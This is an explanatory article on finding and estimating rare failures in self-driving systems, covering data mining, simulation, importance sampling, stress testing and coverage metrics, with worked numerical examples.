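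Small objects were much harder to find. One system, BLIP2, scored 13.51% on the largest third of objects and 1.45% on the smallest third. Small objects matter for safety because debris on a freeway still looks small when a car has to start braking for it. Other mistakes came from confusing related things. A search for medical staff returned ambulances, a search for cows returned road signs with cows on them, and a dirty windscreen was mistaken for fog.

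Training on examples from the dataset raised BLIP2's score for text queries from 9.14% to 12.06%. Dividing each image into regions and examining them separately also helped, but took more computation. Speed limits which methods engineers can use. With a good index, BLIP2 searched the whole test set in 0.28 seconds, whereas a detector that has to combine each query with each image took more than 20 hours.

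### Meteor: from one failure to a class of failures

A search like this needs someone to decide what to look for. Mobileye's tool Meteor automates that decision too. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe it as an agent that repeats five steps:

1. It takes a case that the current model got wrong in the training data and proposes a cause in words. In their example, the model gives too little weight to people whose head or legs are out of view.
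2. It turns this hypothesis into several searches, such as "Torso visible, no legs" and "Feet hidden by car hood".
3. It retrieves matching scenes from Mobileye's archive and keeps the most informative. If there are too few, a generative model produces more, with changes in the weather, the light or the position of objects.
4. It runs the current model on these scenes. If the error is significantly worse than average, the agent accepts the hypothesis. If not, it treats the original failure as a one-off.
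5. It passes the accepted scenes to the training program, and the process starts again with the improved model.

The reasoning behind this concerns what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss,

E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from all driving,

where x is the input, y the right answer, f(x) the model's answer, ℓ the size of the error, and E the average. Meteor's objective is the worst average loss in any one scenario:

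max over s of E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s).

Here s is a scenario that the agent can name, and G(s) is the supply of real and generated variants of that scenario. The agent searches for the s that makes this number largest, and training then adjusts the model to reduce the number.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road. Suppose such a scene makes up one example in a million, and the model has a loss of 1 on it and 0.01 on everything else. Correcting the failure would lower the average loss by only about 0.01%, so ordinary training barely rewards the correction, but the worst-scenario loss would fall from 1 to 0.01.

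Averaging the loss over many variants of a scenario greatly reduces the effect of a single bad label. Minimising the loss on the single worst example would also focus training on rare failures, but one wrongly labelled picture could then dominate it.

The worst-scenario objective ignores how often a scenario occurs, and it reflects severity only if the loss does. It could also get stuck on a scenario that no model can do well on, such as one where two choices are equally good and the recordings include both. Engineers would need to set such cases aside and move on to the next worst.

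Whether a scenario seems worth training for also depends heavily on how the agent words it. Mobileye says that Meteor doesn't pursue "black swan" events, combinations of circumstances that are essentially unrepeatable. The 2023 Cruise crash looks like a black swan if the description includes the other driver, the collision and the exact position of the pedestrian. A broader description, "a person under the car after a collision", makes it part of a class that has many possible variants and is worth training for.

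### Does targeted training work?

Mobileye has published no measured gains from Meteor. Its essays and product announcement give examples of what the tool finds, but no error rates from before and after training. No such figures seem to have appeared elsewhere. The evidence that targeted data helps comes from other teams.

The closest test is by Das, Buxbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks*. They adapted an NVIDIA driving model built for passenger cars so that it could drive heavy lorries. They trained one version on 229 encounters with construction zones or the aftermath of accidents, and another on 14,891 general lorry-driving scenarios, about 65 times as many. They tested both on 26 new encounters with construction and accidents, measuring how far the planned path was from the human driver's over 6.4 seconds.

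The original model was off by an average of 2.64 metres, the model with general data by 1.29 metres, and the model with targeted data by 1.17 metres. When both kinds of training used the same number of scenarios, targeted data gave an error 19–26% lower. But when each model proposed 16 paths and only the best one counted, the model with general data did slightly better, at 0.66 metres against 0.70. The test was small, and the models never controlled a lorry.

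Generated examples can help when real ones are scarce. *M4World* (2026) describes a model that generates driving video. Hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings contained fewer than five clips of a lorry hauling trees, and the model used those clips to generate more. Training on the generated clips helped a detector find such lorries without noticeably harming its ordinary performance.

Retraining can weaken a model's other abilities. Mao and colleagues found that driving models built from general vision-language models had lost some of the knowledge that made the general models attractive for rare situations. One of them, RecogDrive, overlooked kerbs and rocks that its underlying model had recognised before training on driving data. Training on more varied data reduced the loss. So did leaving most of the parameters unchanged, but the model then learned less about driving.

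An updated model therefore needs regression tests. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before major changes, including safety-relevant software updates. Mined clips can supply some of the tests, provided engineers keep those clips out of the training data. The clips also have to be long enough to include the failure being tested. A 20-second clip centred on the decision to stop for a school bus would end ten seconds after that decision, which may be before a faulty car starts moving again.

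### What was never recorded or recognised

A rare event has to pass every stage before it can improve the model. Suppose the car saves half of all events of some kind, the description includes the important detail in 80% of those, a search finds half of the correctly described clips, and reviewers accept 90% of the clips they see. Only 18% of the events would reach the training data. If the stages missed events at random, this would only slow the collection of examples, since some examples of any event that happened often enough would eventually reach the training data.

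But an object that one model fails to recognise is likely to be difficult for other models too. Waymo's driving software and its Critic share the same underlying model, so the Critic may miss some of the same things. Some kinds of event could then have almost no chance of being found, however often they happen. Engineers may need to learn of these events from other people's evidence, such as footage from the cameras on Austin's school buses.

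Mining also can't find events that haven't happened yet, and searching clips separately can miss a danger that involves many cars at once. For example, a clip from before the San Francisco blackout might have shown a Waymo car stop at a dark traffic signal, request confirmation and drive on after a short wait, none of which would have looked like a failure.

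## How can simulation produce failures too rare to wait for?

Engineers can use a simulator to create events that no car has recorded. The driving software steers a virtual car along a virtual street among other moving road users, and the car can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone.

Engineers use simulators to find failures and to estimate how often they would happen on real roads. One clear example of a failure is enough to start a repair, but estimating frequency also requires knowing how common the circumstances are. A method that is good at finding failures can be poor at estimating their frequency.

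A simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic accurately will produce dangerous events as rarely as real traffic does. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) calculates that estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event with a relative error of 1% takes 10 billion ordinary simulations.

### Importance sampling

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the driverless car crashes in 3% of these cases. The crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.03, or 3 per million miles. Estimating this rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 crashes, as in the RAND calculation for deaths, so an ordinary simulation would have to cover about 32 million miles (96 / 0.000003).

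Importance sampling makes the dangerous event more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Let x stand for everything that happens in one mile, P(x) for its probability on real roads and q(x) for its probability in the simulator. C(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The true crash rate is

μ = Σ P(x) × C(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

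μ = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × C(x).

The second sum is an average over simulated miles, in which each crash counts for its weight, P(x) / q(x). Engineers can therefore estimate it by simulating n miles with the altered probabilities, adding up the weights of the crashes and dividing by n.

If they raise the probability of a cut-in from 1 in 10,000 to 10%, each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1, or 0.001. The car now crashes in 0.3% of simulated miles, so 96 crashes take only 32,000 miles. The estimate is 96 × 0.001 / 32,000, which is again 3 crashes per million miles.

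In theory, engineers could need even fewer runs. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes the ideal sampler, which produces only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the crash rate, so one run would be enough to estimate that rate. But engineers would already need to know the crash rate to calculate the weight.

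The estimate also depends on P(x), which has to come from real driving. If drivers in a new city cut in once every 3,000 miles, the true crash rate is more than three times the estimate, and more simulation would not reveal the error. Driving 960,000 real miles would include about 96 cut-ins, enough to measure their frequency to within 20%. That is far less than 32 million miles, but a company can't drive enough to measure the frequency of an event that happens once in a billion miles.

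### A neglected route to a crash

Now suppose that once every 100,000 miles a load also falls off a lorry ahead, and the car crashes in 30% of these cases. This adds another 3 crashes per million miles, so the true rate is 6. The engineers haven't thought of falling loads, and their sampler leaves them as rare as they are in real traffic.

In 32,000 simulated miles, there is about a 92% chance of no crash caused by a falling load. The engineers would then report about 3 crashes per million miles, half the true rate. If one such crash did occur, it would have a weight of about 1.1, because the sampler had not made it more common. That single crash would raise the estimate to about 38 crashes per million miles. Out of twelve teams running the same test, about eleven would report half the true rate and one would report more than six times the true rate. The average over many teams would be right,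 but a company that runs the test once would get a figure that is badly wrong.

The usual precision check doesn't reveal the problem, because the 96 cut-in crashes all have the same weight, which makes the margin of error look small. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) shows that general-purpose samplers can badly underestimate the failure rate in this way when engineers can't analyse the system's internal logic.

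If the simulator contains no falling loads, running it longer will never correct the estimate. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the sampler must be able to produce every kind of failure that can really occur.

One remedy is to mix several samplers, each concentrating on a different danger. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes mixtures built around the likeliest scenarios in each dangerous region. If the engineers also raised the probability of a falling load to 10%, they would weight each resulting crash by 1/10,000 and the total would be correct, but they would first have to discover that falling loads matter.

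Adaptive splitting needs less advance knowledge. It divides a rare event into less rare stages, such as coming within ten metres of another vehicle, then five, then one, then hitting it. The program keeps the runs that come closest to failure, restarts copies of them with new random events, and repeats. If there are six stages and one run in ten passes each, the probability of failure is one in a million, but the program needs only about 6,000 runs, at 1,000 per stage. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) reports better results from this method than from ordinary or importance sampling on several driving rules. The method works best when near misses lead up to the failure. If a car waits correctly at a dark traffic signal and then pulls out because of one wrong classification, there may be no earlier near misses for the program to select.

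Arief and colleagues more cautiously calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. They train a neural network to draw a boundary wide enough to contain all the dangerous cases, then estimate the probability of everything inside it. If the network is poor, the bound is too high, which is safer than being too low. Their guarantee requires danger to increase steadily with the inputs. This is plausible when another car cuts in, since a smaller gap or a larger difference in speed only increases the danger.

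### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set up a contest between the system and a second program that controls the disturbances around it, such as sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. The program learns by reinforcement, like the traffic signal controllers described earlier, but its reward is for making the system fail in a plausible way. Over a whole run, the reward is

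Σ log p(x | s) + B if the run ends in a failure, or

Σ log p(x | s) − d if it doesn't.

Here p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in situation s, B is a bonus, and d is how far the run was from a failure. The distance lets the program learn from near misses before it causes its first crash. Adding logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so with a large enough bonus, the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure earns the highest reward.

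Likelihood matters because almost any car will crash if the other drivers try hard enough. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. Suppose one crash requires a driver to brake hard (a probability of 1 in 1,000) on a slippery patch (1 in 100), while another requires five drivers each to make a different 1-in-20 mistake. The first sequence has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the second 1 in 3.2 million, so the search favours the first.

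Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, and told its developers about the near mid-air collisions they found. The search only has to control the simulator's random numbers and doesn't need access to the system's code. Engineers can replay a failure exactly by using the same numbers again.

A second version of the method runs two releases of the same software side by side and rewards the program for finding cases where the new release fails and the old one doesn't. Waymo introduced this kind of fault in August 2025, when a new predictor caused cars to drive on past school buses. The method could have found this fault only if the simulator had included a stopped school bus and counted moving off as a failure.

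*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the idea to cars and reported that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network, found more probable failures than the tree search used for aircraft. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, noticed that the search tended to find crashes the car could not have avoided, and kept finding the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider variety of failures.

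Even a perfect search for the likeliest failure would not provide a crash rate. If the likeliest failure has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and 1,000 others each have a probability of 1 in 100 million, the others are together 100 times as likely. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) therefore trains several samplers to cover different types of failure and combines their results with importance weights. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, such methods generally can't prove that none exist.

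### Training traffic on critical moments

Realistic traffic makes importance sampling much harder, because a run involves many vehicles making decisions many times a second. The weight of a run is the product of the weights at each step. If P/q is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the final weight is about 13,800, and if it is 0.9, the final weight is about 0.00003. A few runs with enormous weights can dominate the estimate.

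Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed this in a 2023 *Nature* study, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Their virtual drivers behave naturally almost all the time, so most steps have a weight of 1. At certain moments, the simulation raises the probability that a selected vehicle will do something dangerous. A neural network learns when to raise it and by how much.

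The curse of rarity makes such a network hard to train, so dense reinforcement learning removes the uncritical moments from the training data and connects the critical ones. If one vehicle cuts in and another blocks the escape route 2.8 seconds later, the network learns from those two decisions without the 28 uninformative steps between them.

Feng and colleagues first tried this on a simpler task, causing crashes. The network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the test car on a three-lane highway and received a reward for each crash. The method discarded 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining data, in one case by boxing the car in with three vehicles. Ordinary reinforcement learning on all the data made no progress.

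To estimate the crash rate, they used a different reward, which favoured low variance in the weighted result. In 400-metre runs on a two-lane highway, the test car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million runs in natural traffic and 3.21 times per thousand in the trained traffic. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 runs in the trained traffic and 190 million in natural traffic, about 2,100 times as many. This saving was smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in crashes because the crashes had unequal weights, so the estimate needed more of them.

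The researchers checked the result against 234 million runs in natural traffic. At the rate they report, those runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the check could reveal a large bias but not a small one. They also tested a version in which the network trained on data gathered with its own latest strategy. This version caused more and more crashes during training but underestimated the true crash rate, so engineers can't judge a sampler by how many crashes it produces.

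Feng and colleagues then used Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, to drive a real car on two test tracks while the simulator supplied virtual traffic. The crash-rate estimates needed 156 and 117 runs to reach a precision that would have taken more than 20 million runs in natural traffic. The study bases its claim that testing could be about 100,000 times faster on this comparison, and Michigan Engineering (2023) presented the method as a way to make testing much cheaper.

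These figures apply to collisions with other vehicles on roads of various shapes. Feng and colleagues did not model weather, temporary road changes or faulty traffic signals, so q(x) was zero for a flooded street or a work zone, and more runs would not have produced either.

### The Michigan test of Autoware

A University of Michigan group that includes several of the same researchers has since used this approach to assess Autoware more fully. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated Mcity, the university's test track, which has six signalised junctions and three roundabouts. They tested Autoware on 14 driving skills and, separately, measured how often it crashed on complete laps in traffic.

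The researchers first checked their simulated human drivers against Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. The mix of crash types also resembled the one in Ann Arbor, where the track is. This is a better check than most simulators get, but totals can match even when the details are wrong, because errors can cancel out. The researchers had no real measurements of traffic density, speeds or waits at signals to compare with the simulation. Matching the crash rate of human drivers also doesn't show how people would behave around a driverless car.

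Autoware crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers ran about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours on several cloud servers. For software this unsafe, the acceleration was useful but hardly essential, because ordinary simulation would need only about 32,000 miles to measure the crash rate to within 20%, compared with 32 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver.

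The result does not apply to robotaxis in service, and Liu and colleagues say that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's. They also gave Autoware the exact positions of everything around it instead of making it interpret sensor data. The test therefore could not reveal mistakes in perception, and none contributed to Autoware's high crash rate.

The laps exposed a fault at a small roundabout. When another vehicle edged into Autoware's path as it entered, Autoware planned a way around it, hit an internal error and got stuck. The fault appeared only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a tester with a fixed list of positions could easily miss it. The fault also breaks the assumption behind Arief and colleagues' upper bound, since moving the other vehicle closer might make it disappear. The Michigan researchers reported the fault to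 Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

Two other faults involved right of way and prediction. Autoware did not slow down for an aggressive driver entering a roundabout until that driver was in its path, which led to several crashes. It also stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light because it predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light. Its prediction software did not account for traffic lights, a limitation that Autoware's manual already mentioned.

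Liu and colleagues also ran laps on the real track, with a Lincoln running Autoware among virtual vehicles. They saw various crashes like those in the simulation, including one in which a virtual car ran a red light and the Lincoln braked too late. But they again bypassed the perception software, and they report no crash rate from these laps. The crashes show that the failures still occurred with a real car's brakes and steering, but the laps did not test whether real drivers would have behaved like the virtual ones.

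In a separate track test with physical dummies, a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases, five with a turning vehicle and five with a child crossing the road. The researchers meant this as a demonstration, and ten cases are too few to show much more, since a car that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass all ten about 6% of the time.

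### Generated worlds

To test whether a car would recognise an unusual object, a simulator has to produce the images and lidar readings that the car's sensors would record, not just the position and speed of each road user. One method is to reconstruct a real street in three dimensions from a recorded drive. The images degrade if the simulated car moves too far from the original route, because no camera captured the view from there.

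A generative world model fills in the missing view by producing each new moment from the previous ones and from what the car does, much as a video generator continues a clip. In February 2026, Waymo introduced such a model built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo then trained it to generate matching lidar readings.

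Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change the car's actions to see, for example, whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic signals and the other road users. They can also describe a change in words, such as fog or nightfall. They could vary how long the police officer stayed out of view in the crash where cross-traffic hid the officer from a Waymo car. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would record. Waymo considers these simulations the most realistic because they start from real events.

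A simulated scene can look realistic and still be a poor test. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026), a review of the field, lists two common problems. Models can "hallucinate", adding or altering things without a basis in the scene, and they drift over long runs because each generated moment becomes the starting point for the next. An error that grows by 1% per frame is more than seven times as large after 200 frames, or 20 seconds at ten frames a second. If the police officer vanished from the simulation while hidden behind a lorry, the car would be right to drive on and the test would be worthless.

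Waymo acknowledges that longer simulations are harder to keep stable, and has built a more efficient version of its model for them. Its announcement includes many examples but no measure of how closely the car's behaviour in generated scenes matches its behaviour on the road. Waymo can compare generated lidar readings of a parked car with real ones, but it probably has no recording of an elephant to compare, so unusual scenes are the hardest to check.

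A world model also doesn't supply P(x), the real probability of the scene it generates. If the car fails in 10 of 1,000 generated encounters with wrong-way drivers, engineers have ten failures to investigate, but they can't calculate a crash rate without knowing how often the fleet meets wrong-way drivers. If the logs showed one encounter per 2 million miles, a 1% failure rate would mean one failure per 200 million miles. That estimate would hold only if the generated encounters had the same mix of speeds, distances and visibility as real ones, which a prompt such as "a wrong-way driver at night" doesn't ensure.

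### Do simulated failures happen on real roads?

The roundabout fault is good evidence that a simulator can expose real mistakes in software, because the developers found something to repair. Ghosh and colleagues provide broader evidence from work zones. They converted dashcam videos from 17 American cities into 4,244 simulated scenes and tested planning programs in them. The best program scored 57.5 out of 100, and the three that relied entirely on learning scored between 17.7 and 32.7. Many of the programs failed to change lanes where cones required it, and Ghosh and colleagues note the same problem in commercial driverless cars.

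The researchers checked each scene by replaying the human driver's path through it. The drivers had all got through without incident, so a low score for the replay probably meant a mistake in the reconstruction. Removing scenes that scored below 90 left 2,201 for the tests. This may have removed some accurate scenes too, because replays of human driving in an established set of difficult scenes score only 85. The planning programs were research models that received exact information about nearby objects, so their scores don't predict how often a robotaxi would fail.

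Experiments with training data give a less favourable picture of realism. If simulated scenes were equivalent to real ones, adding them to the training data should help any model. *RoboTron-Sim* simulated 13 types of rare danger, along with more night driving and rain, and tested models on real recordings. A conventional driving model improved by only about 1% on difficult scenes. A model adapted to handle the differences between simulated and real cameras, and given the type of each scene, cut its error on difficult scenes by 48%. The simulated scenes therefore contained useful information, but the conventional model could apply little of it to real streets. The test compared planned paths with recorded ones and did not let the models drive.

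Liu and Feng point out that an inaccurate simulator can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. Failures that occur only in the simulator waste engineers' time and may lead them to make the car too cautious. Failures that the simulator misses are worse, because nobody investigates them. Waymo's software has driven billions of simulated miles, yet its cars passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes. Outsiders can't tell whether the simulations left out these situations, modelled them wrongly, or revealed the failures without leading to an adequate fix. They also can't tell how many other failures the simulations prevented.

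A more direct test would use failures that have already happened. A company could put the software version that drove past the closure signs in Phoenix into a simulation of the same ramps and see whether it drove past them again. If the virtual car stopped, the simulation would be missing something that mattered on the road. Repeating this for every recorded failure would show what share the simulator can reproduce. The company could also list the failures it found in simulation before a release and later check which ones occurred in service, though successful fixes would prevent many of them. No robotaxi operator appears to have published either comparison.

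## How can anyone tell when enough scenarios have been tested?

With recorded driving and a simulator, a company can produce more test scenarios than it could ever run, so it needs a rule for stopping. Engineers usually base the rule on coverage, the share of a defined set of situations that testing has exercised. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) gives a typical definition:

coverage = kinds of scenario observed / kinds of scenario on the list.

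A team can raise its coverage by observing more kinds of scenario or by shortening the list of kinds it counts. If it has observed 90 of 100 kinds and drops the other ten as unrealistic, coverage rises from 90% to 100% without any new tests. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without seeing the list.

### What goes on the list

The shortest list contains the conditions in the operational design domain. In the University of Michigan's tests of Autoware, these were typical American city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daytime and sunny or cloudy weather. Checking tests against such a list can reveal obvious gaps, such as when a company offers night rides but has tested only by day. But a car could cover the whole Michigan list in an afternoon without meeting a work zone or a wrong-way driver, though either can turn up under any of the listed conditions.

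Engineers can list every combination of conditions, such as the road layout and the speed of the nearest vehicle, but the list quickly becomes too long to test in full.

A third option is to list the types of scenario found in recordings. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, collected more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. They achieved 100% coverage under certain conditions, which means the scenarios captured what the recordings contained. They leave the question of whether the recordings themselves are complete to future research.

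*Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) estimates how complete a dataset is by fitting a curve to how coverage grows as scenarios are added. It estimates that one dataset, with 13,599 examples, is 81.52% complete. But it describes each example only by the road users' speeds at the start and end, so a person carrying a disco ball at walking pace would not increase the measured coverage.

A list drawn from accidents has other gaps. *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving*, by Song, Hu and colleagues, derives thirty critical scenarios from accident datasets and existing tests. It finds that the datasets cover common highway and city conflicts fairly well but include too few rural hazards and combinations of bad conditions.

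Software can sort scenes into kinds with little computation. The small model in *SCOUT* (2025) does this using features the car's software has already computed, and its developers tried it on 90,000 real scenes from the driverless-vehicle company Nuro. This makes it easier to count the kinds on a list, but someone still has to justify the list. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) argues that engineers need either a classification they can defend as complete or a reason for each exclusion. This is easier for highways than for city streets. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) considers the typical objects and behaviour on highways to be known.

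### Ten factors with five values each

Suppose engineers describe a scenario by ten factors, each with five possible values. The number of combinations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

If a driving scenario has ten factors and each can take five values, there are about 9.8 million combinations. At a minute of simulation each, a thousand computers could run them all in about a week. With 20 factors, the same computers would need about 181,000 years.

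Combinatorial testing shortens the list of scenarios by assuming that most failures depend on only a few factors in combination. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2019) suggests the method for testing sensors and decision software. It also describes a failure that depends on two factors. A detector recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then rejects the detection because the speed is implausible for a pedestrian. Testing pedestrians at walking pace and vehicles at 15 mph would miss the fault, but tests covering every pair of values would include a pedestrian at 15 mph.

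Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 in all. One test covers 45 of them at once. A random test has a 1 in 25 chance of including any given pair of values, so there is always some test that covers at least 1/25 of those still missing. If a program keeps choosing such tests, the number missing after N tests is at most

1,125 × (24/25)^N.

This falls below 1 after 173 tests, so 173 are always enough. Good programs need only about 50.

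Those 50 tests can still miss a failure that depends on three factors, because they can include at most 6,000 of the 15,000 possible three-way combinations of values. The crash in which a Waymo car lost sight of a police officer probably depended on three factors: an officer signalling "stop", traffic blocking the view, and a vehicle hidden behind an obstruction. Without the hidden vehicle, the car would have moved off too early but hit nothing, and if it had had a clear view of the officer, it would presumably have kept waiting.

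By the same argument as for pairs, about 1,200 tests are enough to cover every three-way combination. That is manageable in a simulator, but a failure may occur only when four factors combine, or at a value between the five the engineers chose. The tests also miss any factor that nobody listed.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The unseen mass is the probability that the next situation is of a kind not yet observed. Engineers can estimate it without knowing what the missing kinds are, using a method called Good-Turing estimation. *STADS* (2018) traces the method to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma codes in the Second World War.

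Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 anomalies, and 800 of them are the only example of their kind. Each of those 800, or 8% of the recordings, would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The next anomaly therefore has about an 8% chance of being of a kind the fleet hasn't recorded.

The algebra gives the same answer. Let pᵢ be the probability that an anomaly is of kind i, n the number of recordings and f₁ the number of kinds recorded exactly once. The average value of f₁ is

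Σ n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1).

After n − 1 recordings, kind i is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1), and the next anomaly is of that kind with probability pᵢ. The average unseen mass is therefore

Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1),

which is the average of f₁ divided by n. One recording more or less hardly matters when n is 10,000, so the estimate is f₁/n, or 800/10,000.

Software testers already use this formula. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if random tests have not yet revealed an error, the estimate puts an upper limit on the chance that the next test will, because an error would be a new kind of result.

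The estimate doesn't show how heavy the tail is. The 8% could consist of 800 unseen kinds that each account for one anomaly in 10,000, or 80,000 kinds that each account for one in a million.

The estimate also leaves out how dangerous the new kinds of anomaly are. If the fleet records an anomaly every 1,000 miles, it meets a new kind about every 12,500 miles. If one new kind in 1,000 led to a serious injury, that would be one injury every 12.5 million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have a serious crash about every 4.8 million miles. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, but a company could estimate the real rate by checking how its cars handled their first encounter with each known kind. It could then decide when to stop testing based on both how often new situations arise and how badly they tend to go.

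### What breaks the estimate

The formula assumes that the next anomaly comes from the same mix as the recorded ones. If the fleet collected its 10,000 anomalies in Phoenix and then moves to Denver, the 8% no longer applies, and the Phoenix data can't show what the new figure is. New roadworks or a new type of scooter can change the mix in the original city too.

The result also depends on how engineers divide the anomalies into kinds. If they put everything under "person", "vehicle" or "object", no kind will appear only once and the estimate will be zero. If they record the colour of every coat, almost every anomaly will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. One sensible rule is to separate cases that require different responses from the car. A stop sign fixed in the ground and one held by a construction worker would then be different kinds, but a person in a red coat and a person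 in a blue coat would not.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) use data from wearable motion sensors to show the effect of finer categories. They divided the same 1,533 recordings first into 14 activities, then into 44 categories by adding the sensor's tilt, and then into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. At each step, a larger share of the data fell into categories with too few examples.

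When they divided the data even more finely, about 95% of the probability lay in categories with fewer than five examples. They found the same share in records of 275 hospital admissions, and take this as evidence of a general property of machine learning. A simpler explanation is that they divided two small datasets very finely. They also calculated these results from observed frequencies, which give unseen categories a probability of zero, instead of using the Good-Turing formula.

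Finally, the formula assumes that the recordings are independent. Suppose every car saves two clips of each anomaly, and the engineers count them separately. The collection grows to 20,000 clips, no kind appears only once, and the estimate falls from 8% to zero, even though the cars have encountered nothing new. Different cars can also record the same event. Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during the San Francisco blackout, but for this purpose they were all one event. Engineers therefore have to count separate events and decide, for example, whether five cars entering closed freeway lanes on the same day met one closure or several.

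### Collecting the full set

The "coupon collector" problem asks how many packets someone has to buy to get every card in a set. If there are k equally common cards and j are still missing, the next packet contains a new one with probability j/k, so the average wait is k/j packets. The average total is

k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k).

For 100 cards, that comes to about 519 packets, and the last ten cards account for 293 of them.

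Some road scenarios are rarer than others, and the rarest ones determine how much data a team needs. If a category has probability p, the chance of missing it in n scenarios is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, the same rule as for crash-free miles.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the problem to the HighD recordings. They trained a neural network to sort three-second scenes of up to nine vehicles into categories. Then they added one imaginary category of known rarity and simulated drawing scenes at random until every category had appeared. The table shows how many scenes a dataset would need for a 95% chance of including every category.

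| Categories in use | Imaginary category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The training set had 9,841 scenes. At the 1-in-1,000 level, that is more than enough with 64 categories but far too few with 128, so the same recordings can be complete or incomplete depending on how finely the network divides them. The jump to 29,986 suggests that at least one of the 128 categories contained a single scene, since a category with a frequency of 1 in 9,841 needs about 29,500 draws. In the last column, the imaginary category is so rare that the number of other categories hardly matters.

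These figures don't show how much highway driving is enough. Roßberg and colleagues selected roughly equal numbers of scenes with a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right and no lane change, so the categories' frequencies differ from those in real traffic. Even the rarest category in the table is fairly common for the long tail. If three-second scenes followed each other without a break, a one-in-100,000 scene would occur about every 83 hours, or every 5,000 miles at 60 mph. A complete dataset also has to contain only one scene of each kind, which shows that the kind exists but not that a car handles it well.

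### Unknown and unsafe

ISO 21448 is an international standard that covers dangers that arise even when nothing in the car is broken. For example, an emergency braking system may mistake a road sign for a vehicle and brake. The 2019 version was mainly for driver assistance. ISO (2022) extended the standard to every level of automation and added monitoring after the car goes into service.

The standard divides scenarios into four areas. Area 1 contains known safe scenarios, and engineers should preserve or enlarge it. Area 2 contains known unsafe scenarios, which engineers should address by improving the car or restricting its use. Area 3 contains unknown unsafe scenarios. Area 4 contains unknown safe scenarios, and the 2019 version requires no work on them.

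Scenarios can move between areas in both directions. The update that made Waymo's cars drive on past stopped school buses would have moved a known safe scenario into the unknown unsafe area. Finding the fault made the scenario known, but later violations show that at least some variants stayed unsafe after the fix. The 2019 version advises engineers to regression-test every known trigger of dangerous behaviour before each release.

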